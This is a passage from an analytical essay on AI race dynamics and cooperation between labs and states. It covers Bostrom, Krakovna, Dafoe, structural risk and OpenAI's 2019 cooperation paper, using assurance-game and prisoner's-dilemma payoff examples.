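A later forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied this reasoning to DeepMind and OpenAI, the two best-known labs. It argued that both had put at least some resources into safety research, but that unknown groups using OpenAI's published work might not do so. It also argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a close competitor.

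### The case for spreading power

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes a monopoly on the benefits of AI less likely and allows more people's preferences to shape the future. It would also make computing power more important relative to secret breakthroughs. Since computing power is fairly widely distributed and money can buy it, influence over AI might then reflect existing wealth and political power more than the luck of one lab. But if hardware was already plentiful and only a final idea was missing, openness could help a small group find that idea and take control.

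The case is stronger for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, so even a slightly earlier arrival of life-extending technology could matter greatly to such a person. Bostrom's argument about galaxies also gives them a reason to want the benefits spread widely.

Bostrom suggested that outsiders could also improve safety. He thought developers could deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outside experts might correct that bias, and might be more willing than insiders to work on a problem whose solution benefits everyone. Bill Hibbard, an advocate of transparency, defended open-source AI on political grounds against Alexander's objection. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he wrote that he wanted public opinion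 to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects.

Bostrom was much less persuaded by Altman's argument that many AIs would restrain one another. He observed that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived beside them. AIs built from the same public code might also share the same flaw. And some future weapon might be so much easier to use than to defend against that a single user could do catastrophic harm. He tentatively concluded that, if the priority is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, the political effects of a closer race also looked negative overall.

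Altman and Bostrom both considered a world with many AI developers but reached opposite conclusions. Adding careful developers helps if nine of them have time to contain a reckless tenth. But if the first unsafe superintelligence determines the outcome, the caution of the other nine makes no difference unless the tenth also holds back. They therefore disagreed largely about how fast AI would advance and whether defence could keep up with attack, and none of these writers could settle those questions.

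### Which kinds of openness

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued that AI development could be partly open. She separated technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. In her view, releasing all the code for a general AI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. But a developer might publish the part that defines the AI's goal and withhold the part that makes the AI good at achieving it, so that outsiders could check whether the goal reflected society's values.

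Krakovna proposed that the leading companies write joint guidelines on what to share. She noted that outsiders would find it hard to verify how much a company was sharing, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. Without enforcement, guidelines could still work among companies that wanted to follow them as long as the others did, but a company that gained by breaking them would probably do so. Krakovna did not say which kind of company she had in mind.

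Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness. He considered openness about safety methods clearly good, provided that it did not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities would help society plan and help governments see when to intervene, but it could also intensify a race, as it could in the Oxford model. Openness about science and code might do little harm early on, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage. A lab could therefore start open and close later, much as Sutskever had privately proposed. But Bostrom pointed out that a lab free to stop sharing has made no credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI.

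### Trust, goals and coordination

Bostrom wrote that openness about values, goals and governance might "foster trust and reduce pressures to compromise safety". A developer would have less reason to fear losing if it learned that its rival would use AI for the common good. Learning this would change the developer's estimate of its own payoffs, as lower enmity does in the race model. It could also make the developer think its rival is more likely to be careful, which is what matters in an assurance game.

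Bostrom's practical suggestions include both kinds of remedy. Companies could change the payoffs by holding each other's stock, much as he had proposed in *Superintelligence*. They could also appoint a trusted neutral party to monitor progress, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps settle disputes. Monitoring would mainly help developers who were already willing to hold back if the others did.

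Bostrom's paper uses the language of coordination but does not describe an assurance game. He wrote that a larger pool of competitors would find it harder to "coordinate to avoid a risk race to the bottom". "Coordinate" fits developers who all want the careful outcome and doubt one another, but people also use it for agreements that each party would like to break. Bostrom did not specify the developers' preferences, and in the sentence before the quoted one he assumed that a large enough pool contains a team willing to go ahead without safeguards. If that team would do so even when everyone else waited, it is Alexander's Dr. Amoral, and the others must restrain it or stay ahead of it. Reassurance might be enough if the team would go ahead only because it expected to be overtaken.

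A lab's account of its own goals would not reliably distinguish the two cases. In a note on whether exceptionally altruistic groups should admit outsiders, Bostrom warned that most groups will probably see themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented "whether or not they really are so".

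## The 2018 Oxford research agenda and the idea of structural risk

Bostrom's papers left open whether a developer skimps on safety out of fear of its rivals or for its own gain. By 2017 researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were trying to turn such questions into a field of study. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, drafted a long list of research questions that July and released version 1.0 in August 2018. He wrote the agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), for scholars, policymakers and donors who give priority to extreme risks, many of them effective altruists.

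Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and a gradual loss of what people care about as competition forces them to trade it for power and wealth. Racing makes the third more likely, because safety work plausibly takes time and money. He described all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Externalities often produce a prisoner's dilemma, since a lab that bears little of the damage from its own haste has little reason to slow down, even if its rival is careful. A lab that expected a disaster to kill its own staff would have more reason to slow down, because it would bear much of the damage itself.

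### What makes a competition a race

Dafoe defined a technology race solely by the presence of "large gains from relative advantage". Such gains give competitors strong incentives to sacrifice safety, transparency and accountability for a better chance of getting ahead. He worried that safe AI might depend almost entirely on great caution before deployment, which a race discourages.

In the two-lab example, neither lab gains an advantage when both are careful or both are hasty. A race therefore raises *c*, the payoff for being hasty alone, and lowers *b*, the payoff for being careful alone. Suppose it adds *g* to *c* and takes *g* from *b*, starting from the assurance game with *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1. The trust threshold becomes

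(1 + *g*) / ((1 − *g*) + (1 + *g*)) = (1 + *g*) / 2.

If relative advantage brings no gain (*g* = 0), the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 75 per cent when *g* is 0.5 and to 90 per cent when *g* is 0.8. At *g* = 1 a lab gains nothing from taking care even if it is certain that its rival will, and above 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe's definition covers both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, and the size of the advantage determines which one the labs are in.

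His section on races is mostly questions. He asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, as the Oxford model implied, and cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which racers compete hardest when they are far apart. He also asked how sure a leading team could be of its rivals' performance, whether it could keep its lead by closing off its research, and which states might form coalitions.

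Dafoe also asked what might set off a race. One of his examples was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race, but public alarm changed US technology policy within months. A race can therefore start even if a government would rather avoid it. In this section Dafoe did not ask whether a racer would give up a possible lead if its rivals were careful, the question that distinguishes an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma.

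### What safety costs

The temptation to rush also depends on how much performance developers must give up for safety. Dafoe used the term "safety production function" for how safety depends on the money, computing power, talent and testing time put into it. If safety takes little away from performance, and a slightly better system brings little extra money or power, he thought the problem would probably be manageable. If safety takes a lot away from performance, or small advantages are very valuable, the world might need more extreme solutions.

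He sorted existing opinions by how much preventing a catastrophe would add to the cost of developing a system. The increase is 1 to 10 per cent on the easy view, 10 to 100 per cent on the medium view, and more than 100 per cent on the hard view. He compared the task, on the hard view, to building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having made a test launch.

People who held the medium view could still disagree about incentives. Some thought companies already had good reason to be careful, as they do when they build bridges. In that case, the payoff *a* is higher than *c* and *b* is higher than *d*, so a lab does better by being careful whatever its rivals do and does not need to trust them. Others expected incentives to improve after a few accidents led to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation, which assumes that the world can recover from those accidents. A third group expected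 humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. The pessimists thought that profit, power, misperception and overconfidence would keep developers from being patient enough. Dafoe did not choose between these views, which allow for other situations besides an assurance game.

### Six conditions for cooperation

Dafoe came closest to a theory of trust with six conjectures about when states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI, meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Each conjecture corresponds to a payoff or to *p*, the probability that the other side will cooperate, although Dafoe did not link them to a game.

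| Cooperation is more likely when | Payoff or belief affected | Dafoe's view of AI compared with other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides see a strong interest in agreement | Higher *a*, lower *c*, lower *d* | Could be better, if they come to see the danger of racing and the gains from cooperating |
| 2. They already trust each other | Higher *p* | Could be better, given relations between China and the West |
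| 3. They agree on what compliance means | What counts as careful, and so *p* | Worse |
| 4. They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | More accurate *p* | Worse, though technology might help |
| 5. Being cheated does little harm | Higher *b* | Worse, though technology might help |
| 6. There is otherwise little to gain from cheating | Lower *c* | Worse |

The third condition matters because, in the simple game, both states agree on what "careful" means. If one state considers a month of testing adequate and another considers it reckless, each can keep its word as it understands it and still seem to the other to be cheating. The fourth condition can affect payoffs as well as beliefs. A state that detects cheating early can respond before it has lost much, which raises *b* for the victim and lowers *c* for the cheat.

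Dafoe's example of the fifth condition was a long "breakout time", the time a state needs to turn a violation into a dangerous capability. It would also help if technology favoured defence, or if everyone could predict that the next generation of AI would not transform the balance of power. Like Jervis, he thus considered what happens to a party that cooperates and is cheated. If the threshold is one half, raising *b* by half a point lowers it to one third.

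Dafoe judged AI less favourable than other fields on conditions 3 to 6. Conditions 5 and 6 concern *b* and *c*, the two payoffs that large gains from relative advantage make worse, so both conditions will be unfavourable in almost any race that fits his definition. His two hopeful judgements were tentative. The first depended on the parties coming to see racing as an existential risk. The second depended on relations between China and the West, which he considered cooperative by the standards of past arms races, although he mentioned the American trade war in the same document.

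Someone who believed states were in a prisoner's dilemma could accept all six conjectures, because states interact repeatedly and can use verification to tell when to retaliate. The list therefore gives sensible conditions for cooperation but does not show that states have assurance preferences.

The agenda concerns states far more than companies. Its concepts of breakout times and shifts in national power come from arms control and the study of war. Dafoe noted that great powers lack a strong legal structure for making binding commitments, whereas companies in one country can sign contracts and answer to courts. A year later, OpenAI's policy researchers offered a similar list of five factors for companies.

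The mildest institution Dafoe proposed was an international agency that sets safety standards. He thought this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because everyone would then know what counted as compliance. A stronger agency would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, and a third would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly, as the United States once proposed for atomic energy. Standards and verification might be enough for states with assurance preferences, but states with other preferences would need sanctions, enforcement or outside control.

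### Assurance without the word

Dafoe's agenda does not use the words "assurance", "prisoner" or "stag hunt". It uses "coordination" only in remarks about voting, translation and cryptographic technology, none of which concern a race between developers. It uses Jervis's term "security dilemma" once.

Some passages nevertheless fit an assurance game. In his introduction, Dafoe asked what people would need to know "to reassure groups so that they do not act out of fear". Towards the end, he hoped that an appealing, self-enforcing model of AI governance could guide the world out of "a rivalrous equilibrium". An agreement is self-enforcing only if no party gains by breaking it alone, so the world he described must have a cooperative equilibrium as well as a rivalrous one. An assurance game has both, but so can an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

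Dafoe also argued that squabbling over relative gains was foolish if it made safe development less likely, because the benefits of safety and the harm from failure were so large. A party that accepted this argument would probably rank mutual care above a dangerous lead, so *a* would exceed *c*. However, his definition of a race assumes that relative gains are large. He was proposing to change how the parties saw their payoffs, and he had no evidence yet that they already saw them this way.

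The language of coordination does appear in related work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020), a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, says that coordination problems could lead to a race in which developers "throw caution to the wind". But it uses the term broadly. Its first example of a coordination failure is a case in which a doomsday device is so cheap that people could easily build it. Reassuring those who wanted to avoid disaster would not stop one person who was willing to cause it. The chapter's remedies range from stronger norms of cooperation to letting one actor become powerful enough to stabilise the world alone.

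Dafoe also used the phrase "the coordination problem" in a conference talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, by quoting Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind. On a slide headed "Corner-Cutting", he reproduced Hassabis's remark from January 2017 that the problem deserved attention because a harmful race to the finish would lead developers to cut safety. In a fuller version on a blog by the Trustless Computing Association, Hassabis explained that this would happen because safety work does not add to an AI's capability and may even hold it back a little. He expected the problem to be hard to solve among national governments.

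Hassabis wanted to avoid mutual haste, so he presumably ranked *a* above *d*, as players in both games do. He did not say whether DeepMind would pass up a lead if its rivals were careful, so his remark does not show how he ranked *a* and *c*. As head of a competing lab, he also had an interest in urging everyone to show restraint.

Hassabis has continued to make the argument. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. By June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was worried about a race to the bottom among the top labs and wanted regulation that could keep pace with the technology. Players in either game might want such rules, since they can reassure players who are willing to cooperate and penalise those who aren't.

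### Misuse, accident and structure

Dafoe's agenda also introduced "AI systemic risks", bad outcomes that emerge from a system of competing and cooperating agents. For example, even without malfunction or misuse, AI might make an inadvertent nuclear war more likely by changing the strategic situation before states had built the norms and institutions to deal with it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe developed this idea under the name "structural risk" in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale and an affiliate of Dafoe's centre. Their article appeared on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, and they thanked OpenAI and the Oxford institute for support.

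Writers on AI policy at the time usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt politics. In an accident, the AI behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so the usual remedies are to stop the malicious user or find a more careful engineer.

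A structural view looks further back, at people's incentives and the environment in which they act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, the trains worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

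In "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent changed its behaviour. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set off the slide.

How far this holds depends on the game. Suppose both labs in the two-lab example are hasty and one visibly becomes careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, its rival stays hasty because it gets 4 that way and only 3 by becoming careful. The first lab's change may do little good if the hasty lab then finishes first. In the assurance game, the rival gets 3 by becoming careful and only 2 by staying hasty, so one lab's decision leads both to be careful.

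Now suppose there are eight labs, each of which will be careful only if all the others are. If one becomes careful, each of the remaining seven still faces six hasty rivals and has no reason to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim therefore fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game with many players, but not an assurance game between two players who can observe and respond to each other's moves.

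### The Uber crash

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

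More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that those engineers would have faced the same career and market pressures. Within a country, lawmakers, agencies and courts can change such pressures by setting rules and liability that all companies know about and accept, even if grudgingly, but regulators often lack the money or expertise to do so. No comparable authority exists between countries.

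Rivals appear in the Uber story mainly as a standard of comparison. If every other company had kept its emergency brakes on, Uber's engineers might have done the same, as in an assurance game, because abrupt stops would no longer have made their car look bad. Or they might have seen a chance to offer the smoothest ride on the market, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The reported facts fit both games. Because their unit was under threat, the engineers might also have been tempted to switch off the brake even without a close rival.

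### Bob Work's condition

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example from military policy fits an assurance game much better. Robert Work, the American deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents but could react faster than people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him as saying he thought the United States would pursue them only "if it turns out our adversaries do" and the speed of their machines puts American forces at a disadvantage.

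Cooperation here means not deploying autonomous weapons. Work would rather have neither side use them than be the only side that does, so *a* is above *c*. If the adversary's weapons gave it an important advantage, he would rather have both sides use them than be the only side without them, so *d* is above *b*. These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. He is slightly more patient than the standard player, because he would continue to hold back alone if the adversary's weapons gave it no important advantage.

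Work's other statements help explain the first preference. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that the American military would have no interest in unleashing an unsupervised killing machine because of law, policy and tradition. The NZ Herald reported that, while still in office, he said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, except when things happen faster than people can react.

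He did not expect every adversary to share this reluctance. In the same report, he said that authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act independently because a handful of leaders could control them without relying on the judgement of their troops. Such a regime might adopt the weapons whatever the United States did. Under the payoffs of the assurance game, the United States would then get 0 by abstaining and 1 by adopting them, so it would adopt them too. Both sides would end up with the weapons, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the United States had assurance preferences, and American promises of restraint would not prevent this.

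The two sides might also disagree about what restraint means. In Hot Air's *How would autonomous weapons systems work?* (2018), a repost of a magazine article, Work counted a weapon as truly autonomous only if it decides everything about who and what it destroys once a human has released it. At the Pentagon he had led the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to counter larger forces with better technology, including AI and machine autonomy. The United States could automate much of warfare and still be cooperating by Work's definition. An adversary with a stricter definition of restraint would think the United States had already defected, which is the problem behind Dafoe's third condition.

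AI could also distort the beliefs that restraint depends on. Work imagined a Chinese command centre whose AI concludes that the Americans are about to attack and recommends striking first. Commanders who trusted the AI would put *p* far too low and might start a war that neither side wanted, even though the AI only gave advice and controlled no weapons.

Work's statement shows how one official described American preferences. It cannot show what the United States would do in a crisis or what any AI lab wants. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to show that competition can make a risky system's extra performance seem essential, but they did not say which game-theory model fits that competition.

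### Several games under one name

Their other examples involve quite different incentives.

| Example | Source of the pressure | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy | Each state fears losing its weapons to a first strike | Assurance game, if both states are defensive |
| AI strengthens attack more than defence in cyber operations | States break into each other's networks early, from fear or for advantage | Either |
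| AI makes it cheaper to replace workers | A company saves money whatever other companies do | Neither, if the harm falls on workers |
| AI makes personal data more profitable | A company profits from collecting data whatever others do | Neither, if the harm falls on users |
| AI favours large companies | Growth lowers a company's costs | Neither |

In the last three cases, companies might do well while everyone else suffers. These cases may not even be prisoner's dilemmas, because in a prisoner's dilemma the players themselves are worse off when all defect than when all cooperate. Reassuring one company about another's intentions would not protect workers or users from either company.

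Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that solving structural problems would require collective action, and that even countries that saw one another as competitors could gain from it. The term "collective action problem" covers both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. They wrote that new norms would need, among other things, a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits and technical means of monitoring them, much like Dafoe's earlier conditions. They also listed the political means to punish rule-breakers, which matter most in a prisoner's dilemma.

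### Later uses of the term

Other writers quickly adopted the idea of structural risk, and some applied it to the race itself. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) treated the race as a systemic risk that arises when AI interacts with global politics and competitive markets without enough governance. It proposed adding policies aimed at the wider system to the existing ones aimed at individual conduct. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield brought the term into OpenAI's work on companies with *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which counted work on structural risks among the duties of a responsible developer, alongside safety and security.

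By 2022 structural risk had become a standard third category alongside accident and misuse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) presented it as a complement to the other two, and used it to study how AI well short of human ability might contribute to an existential catastrophe. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), on the European Union's AI law, listed all three among the risks that organisations need to manage for economic, legal and ethical reasons. An organisation can study its effect on the wider environment, but managing its own conduct may not relieve pressure created by competition.

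Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argued in a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, that using structural risk as a category caused confusion. They saw structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, by asking which incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. On this view, the Uber crash can be partly an accident and partly structural. If a lab publishes a language model to improve its reputation and someone else uses it to spread lies, the harm involves both misuse and structure. Asking what share of AI risk is structural then makes little sense, but one can ask how far a particular risk would fall if incentives improved.

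A commenter objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, because the engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe. The co-author largely agreed, and later came to think that the three labels added needless abstraction. Harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a mixture. In another comment on the post, a reader recommended lawyers' distinctions between intending a harm, knowing that it will follow, knowingly risking it, and failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. A lab that cuts safety because it fears its rivals would usually be knowingly risking harm, whichever game it is in.

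Later work has also applied the term "structural risk" where developers need not be competing. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, used it for chains of events in the systems around AI that can turn the misuse of AI tools for uncertain decisions into a problem for a whole society. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) finds a structural cause inside a single organisation. It argues that an AI company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice, as organisations did before earlier technological disasters. Assurances from rivals would not by themselves stop this drift.

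Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves structural risks aside because they need their own approaches, but it explains why one developer's precautions may fail. If a single company blocks dangerous uses of its model, an attacker can switch to a less secure model from another company. And if one developer, like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, races ahead with no regard for safety, restraint by the others may achieve little.

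## The 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation between companies

Dafoe's six conditions for cooperation concerned states. In July 2019 OpenAI published a similar analysis of cooperation between companies, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Askell, a philosopher who worked on ethics and policy at OpenAI, had presented this analysis at Harvard that April, in a talk announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019).

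Askell and colleagues asked why a company might neglect safety even if it would rather not, and what would make it more willing to keep up its safety work. Their definition of the problem covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. They do not say which of the two AI companies are in, though two of their footnotes mention the stag hunt.

### Why markets, courts and regulators may not be enough

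A company with no rivals still has reasons to be careful. Customers pay more for products that work, and accidents bring lawsuits, fines and a bad reputation. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which few people would pay much for. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures may be weaker for AI than for cars.

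Customers often cannot judge how safe an AI system is. They could wait to see whether it fails after release, but some failures may be irreversible. The company that developed the system may not know much more than its customers, because neural networks are hard to interpret. If the company is overconfident, it will spend too little on reducing risk. A regulator that cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax.

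Much of the harm also falls on outsiders. Bias in a tool that courts use to assess defendants before trial hurts the defendants more than the courts that buy the tool. If AI makes people trust online sources less, it is hard to say which company should pay. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

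Regulation could fill these gaps, but officials would need a detailed understanding of the technology. Companies can move abroad to escape national rules, and automated systems can do damage faster than anyone can react, as trading algorithms do in stock market flash crashes. Badly designed rules could even increase the risk.

A sudden leap in AI would weaken all these pressures further. A company with cyber weapons ten years ahead of everyone else's could seize resources without pleasing customers, and courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it. Askell and colleagues therefore think that if progress comes in leaps, measures that apply before an accident, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than those that apply afterwards.

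### What competition adds

A company stops spending on safety when the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. It stops sooner in a race, where each place is worth more than the one behind it, because speed earns more. When one company cuts back, its rivals have a reason to do the same, a mechanism that Askell and colleagues took from the Oxford race model. They thought the cuts could continue until winning was barely worth the effort. A winner might even release a system it considered worse than no system at all, only because it expected a rival's to be worse still.

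The argument depends on there being an advantage to being first. The first company may gain a reputation, data, hardware, talented staff and customers who find it hard to switch. But Askell and colleagues warn that being first is not always an advantage, since a company may do better by staying just behind the leader. They set that possibility aside only to keep the analysis simple.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. But they acknowledge that a large technical lead may be worth less than their argument assumes, or that some unidentified factor may discourage such races. Either could also be true of AI.

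Competition between companies can be good for everyone else. In a price war, each company would be better off if all of them kept prices high, but customers benefit from the lower prices. A race that reduces safety is different if it leaves both the public and the companies with less safety than they want. Pollution can have the same structure when it also harms the companies that cause it.

### The five factors

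In the paper's payoff table, two companies can each cooperate or defect. The letters *a* to *d* mean the same as in the earlier two-lab example. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete in every other way. Each company cooperates if its trust in the other, *p*, is above the trust threshold.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more attractive. The first is high trust, and the other four each change one payoff. The table below changes one payoff at a time, starting from *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, which give a threshold of one half. The illustrations come from OpenAI's summary.

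| Factor | Change | New threshold | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | 50% (no change) | Companies reveal what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | *a* from 3 to 4 | 33% | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies exchange ideas |
| Low exposure | *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 33% | A manufacturer that gives up lead solder loses little if a rival does not, because the EU restricts lead |
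| Low advantage | *c* from 2 to 1.5 | 40% | A non-standard USB connector fits few devices |
| Shared downside | *d* from 1 to 0.5 | 33% | The nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident |

Raising *a* by a full point, to 4, doubles what a lab gains by matching a careful rival, from 1 to 2, so the threshold falls to 1 / (2 + 1), or one third. Raising *b* by half a point, to 0.5, halves what a lab loses by being careful alone, and the threshold falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), which is also one third. Lowering *d* by half a point has the same effect. Raising *a* or lowering *c* by half a point would reduce the threshold only to 40 per cent.

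The order reverses when labs fear ruin. If *b* is −9, the threshold is 91 per cent. Raising *b* by one point lowers it to 90 per cent, but raising *a* by one point lowers it to 83 per cent. Where limited effort would help most therefore depends on how much trust the labs already need, which the paper does not estimate.

Not all of the illustrations fit an assurance game. A manufacturer that must give up lead solder to sell in Europe will do so regardless of its rivals, so it does not need to trust them. USB connectors fit better, because a manufacturer wants to follow the standard as long as the others do.

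The label "shared downside" oversimplifies the nuclear example, because an accident at one plant damages the reputation of careful operators too. Suppose an accident lowers every lab's payoff by half a point, and that it is equally likely with one hasty lab or two. Then *b*, *c* and *d* all fall by half a point. The threshold drops to 40 per cent, but only because *c* has fallen. The fall in *d* makes mutual haste less attractive, but the equal fall in *b* makes being careful alone less attractive too, so the two cancel out.

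OpenAI's leaders have since used the argument from low exposure. After OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in a joint post that cautious companies need common safety standards to avoid a competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

### How trust and payoffs interact

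Askell and colleagues stress that the five factors affect one another. If a company's payoffs change in favour of care, its rivals have more reason to expect it to be careful, so they trust it more. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other should trust it more in return. Distrust spreads in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, which can stop a misunderstanding from leading to growing distrust.

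*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* says that more trust makes a player more willing to cooperate, except in anti-coordination games such as Chicken, where each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. The exception should be wider, because trust can also make a player less willing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *c*, the payoff for being hasty when the rival is careful, is 5, and the other payoffs stay at 3 if both are careful, 0 for being careful when the rival is hasty, and 1 if both are hasty. Haste then beats care by 1 if the rival is certain to be hasty and by 2 if the rival is certain to be careful, so a lab that learned to trust its rival would be more tempted to rush.

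One footnote also swaps two factors, listing a rise in *c* and a fall in *b* among the changes that encourage the first company to cooperate. According to the payoff table and the main text, a fall in *c* and a rise in *b* encourage it. The footnote would be right about the second company, because *b* and *c* are reversed in that company's payoffs. The web version still contains the error.

### A definition that lets in the stag hunt

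The philosopher Jon Elster, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, defined a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone is better off if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each person does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". The second condition holds in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game.

Askell and colleagues replaced Elster's last phrase with "given what we expect others will do". The change appears only in a footnote, but it makes the definition depend on beliefs as well as payoffs. In the assurance game with a threshold of one half, two labs have a collective action problem if each thinks the other is 40 per cent likely to be careful. If each raises its estimate to 60 per cent, the problem disappears, even though the payoffs are the same. Askell and colleagues draw the same conclusion in another footnote, where they say that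 people can sometimes solve a collective action problem just by correcting mistaken beliefs about what cooperation is worth.

The looser definition is useful because two labs that rush because they distrust each other have a problem, which Elster's definition would exclude. But it also makes the term less informative, since saying that AI companies face a collective action problem in this sense leaves open whether reassurance could solve it.

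Askell and colleagues write in another footnote that the stag hunt is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. Any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. For example, raising each lab's trust from 40 to 60 per cent solves the assurance game but would do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI's summary comes closer to describing an assurance game than the paper does. According to the summary, even if each company would prefer to compete on safe systems, many believe they can't, because others might beat them to market. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company releases an image recognition model before its engineers have properly tested it in real conditions, for fear that a competitor will take the market. If that fear is the company's only motive, a believable assurance from the competitor would be enough to prevent the early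 release. Neither text includes evidence meant to settle whether real companies have such preferences.

### One equilibrium or two

Askell and colleagues describe the race to the bottom as having "a single equilibrium", in which the companies lose much or all of what they could have gained from coordination. This fits a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Later they write that each company expects to benefit from "being in a better equilibrium", and so has a reason to help the industry coordinate. A one-off prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium, but an assurance game does. They do not explain how the two statements fit together.

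Perhaps the companies would create the better equilibrium themselves, for example by setting up a body that punishes corner-cutting. This would match the paper's stated aim of turning a collective action problem into a situation in which mutual cooperation is rational.

Another answer, which Askell and colleagues suggest in a footnote, is that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, because players can reward cooperation and retaliate against betrayal. Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and that after each round there is a 50 per cent chance of another. A lab can be hasty in every round, or it can be careful until its rival is hasty and then be hasty in every round after that. The average totals are as follows.

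| First lab's plan | Rival is careful until betrayed | Rival is always hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful until betrayed | 6 | 1 |
| Always hasty | 5 | 2 |

Two careful labs each get 3 a round for an average of two rounds, for a total of 6. A lab that betrays a careful rival gets 4 in the first round and then 1 a round for an average of one more round, for a total of 5. These totals form an assurance game, again with a trust threshold of one half. But if the chance of another round is below one in three, a lab gets more by betraying a careful rival than by cooperating with it, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

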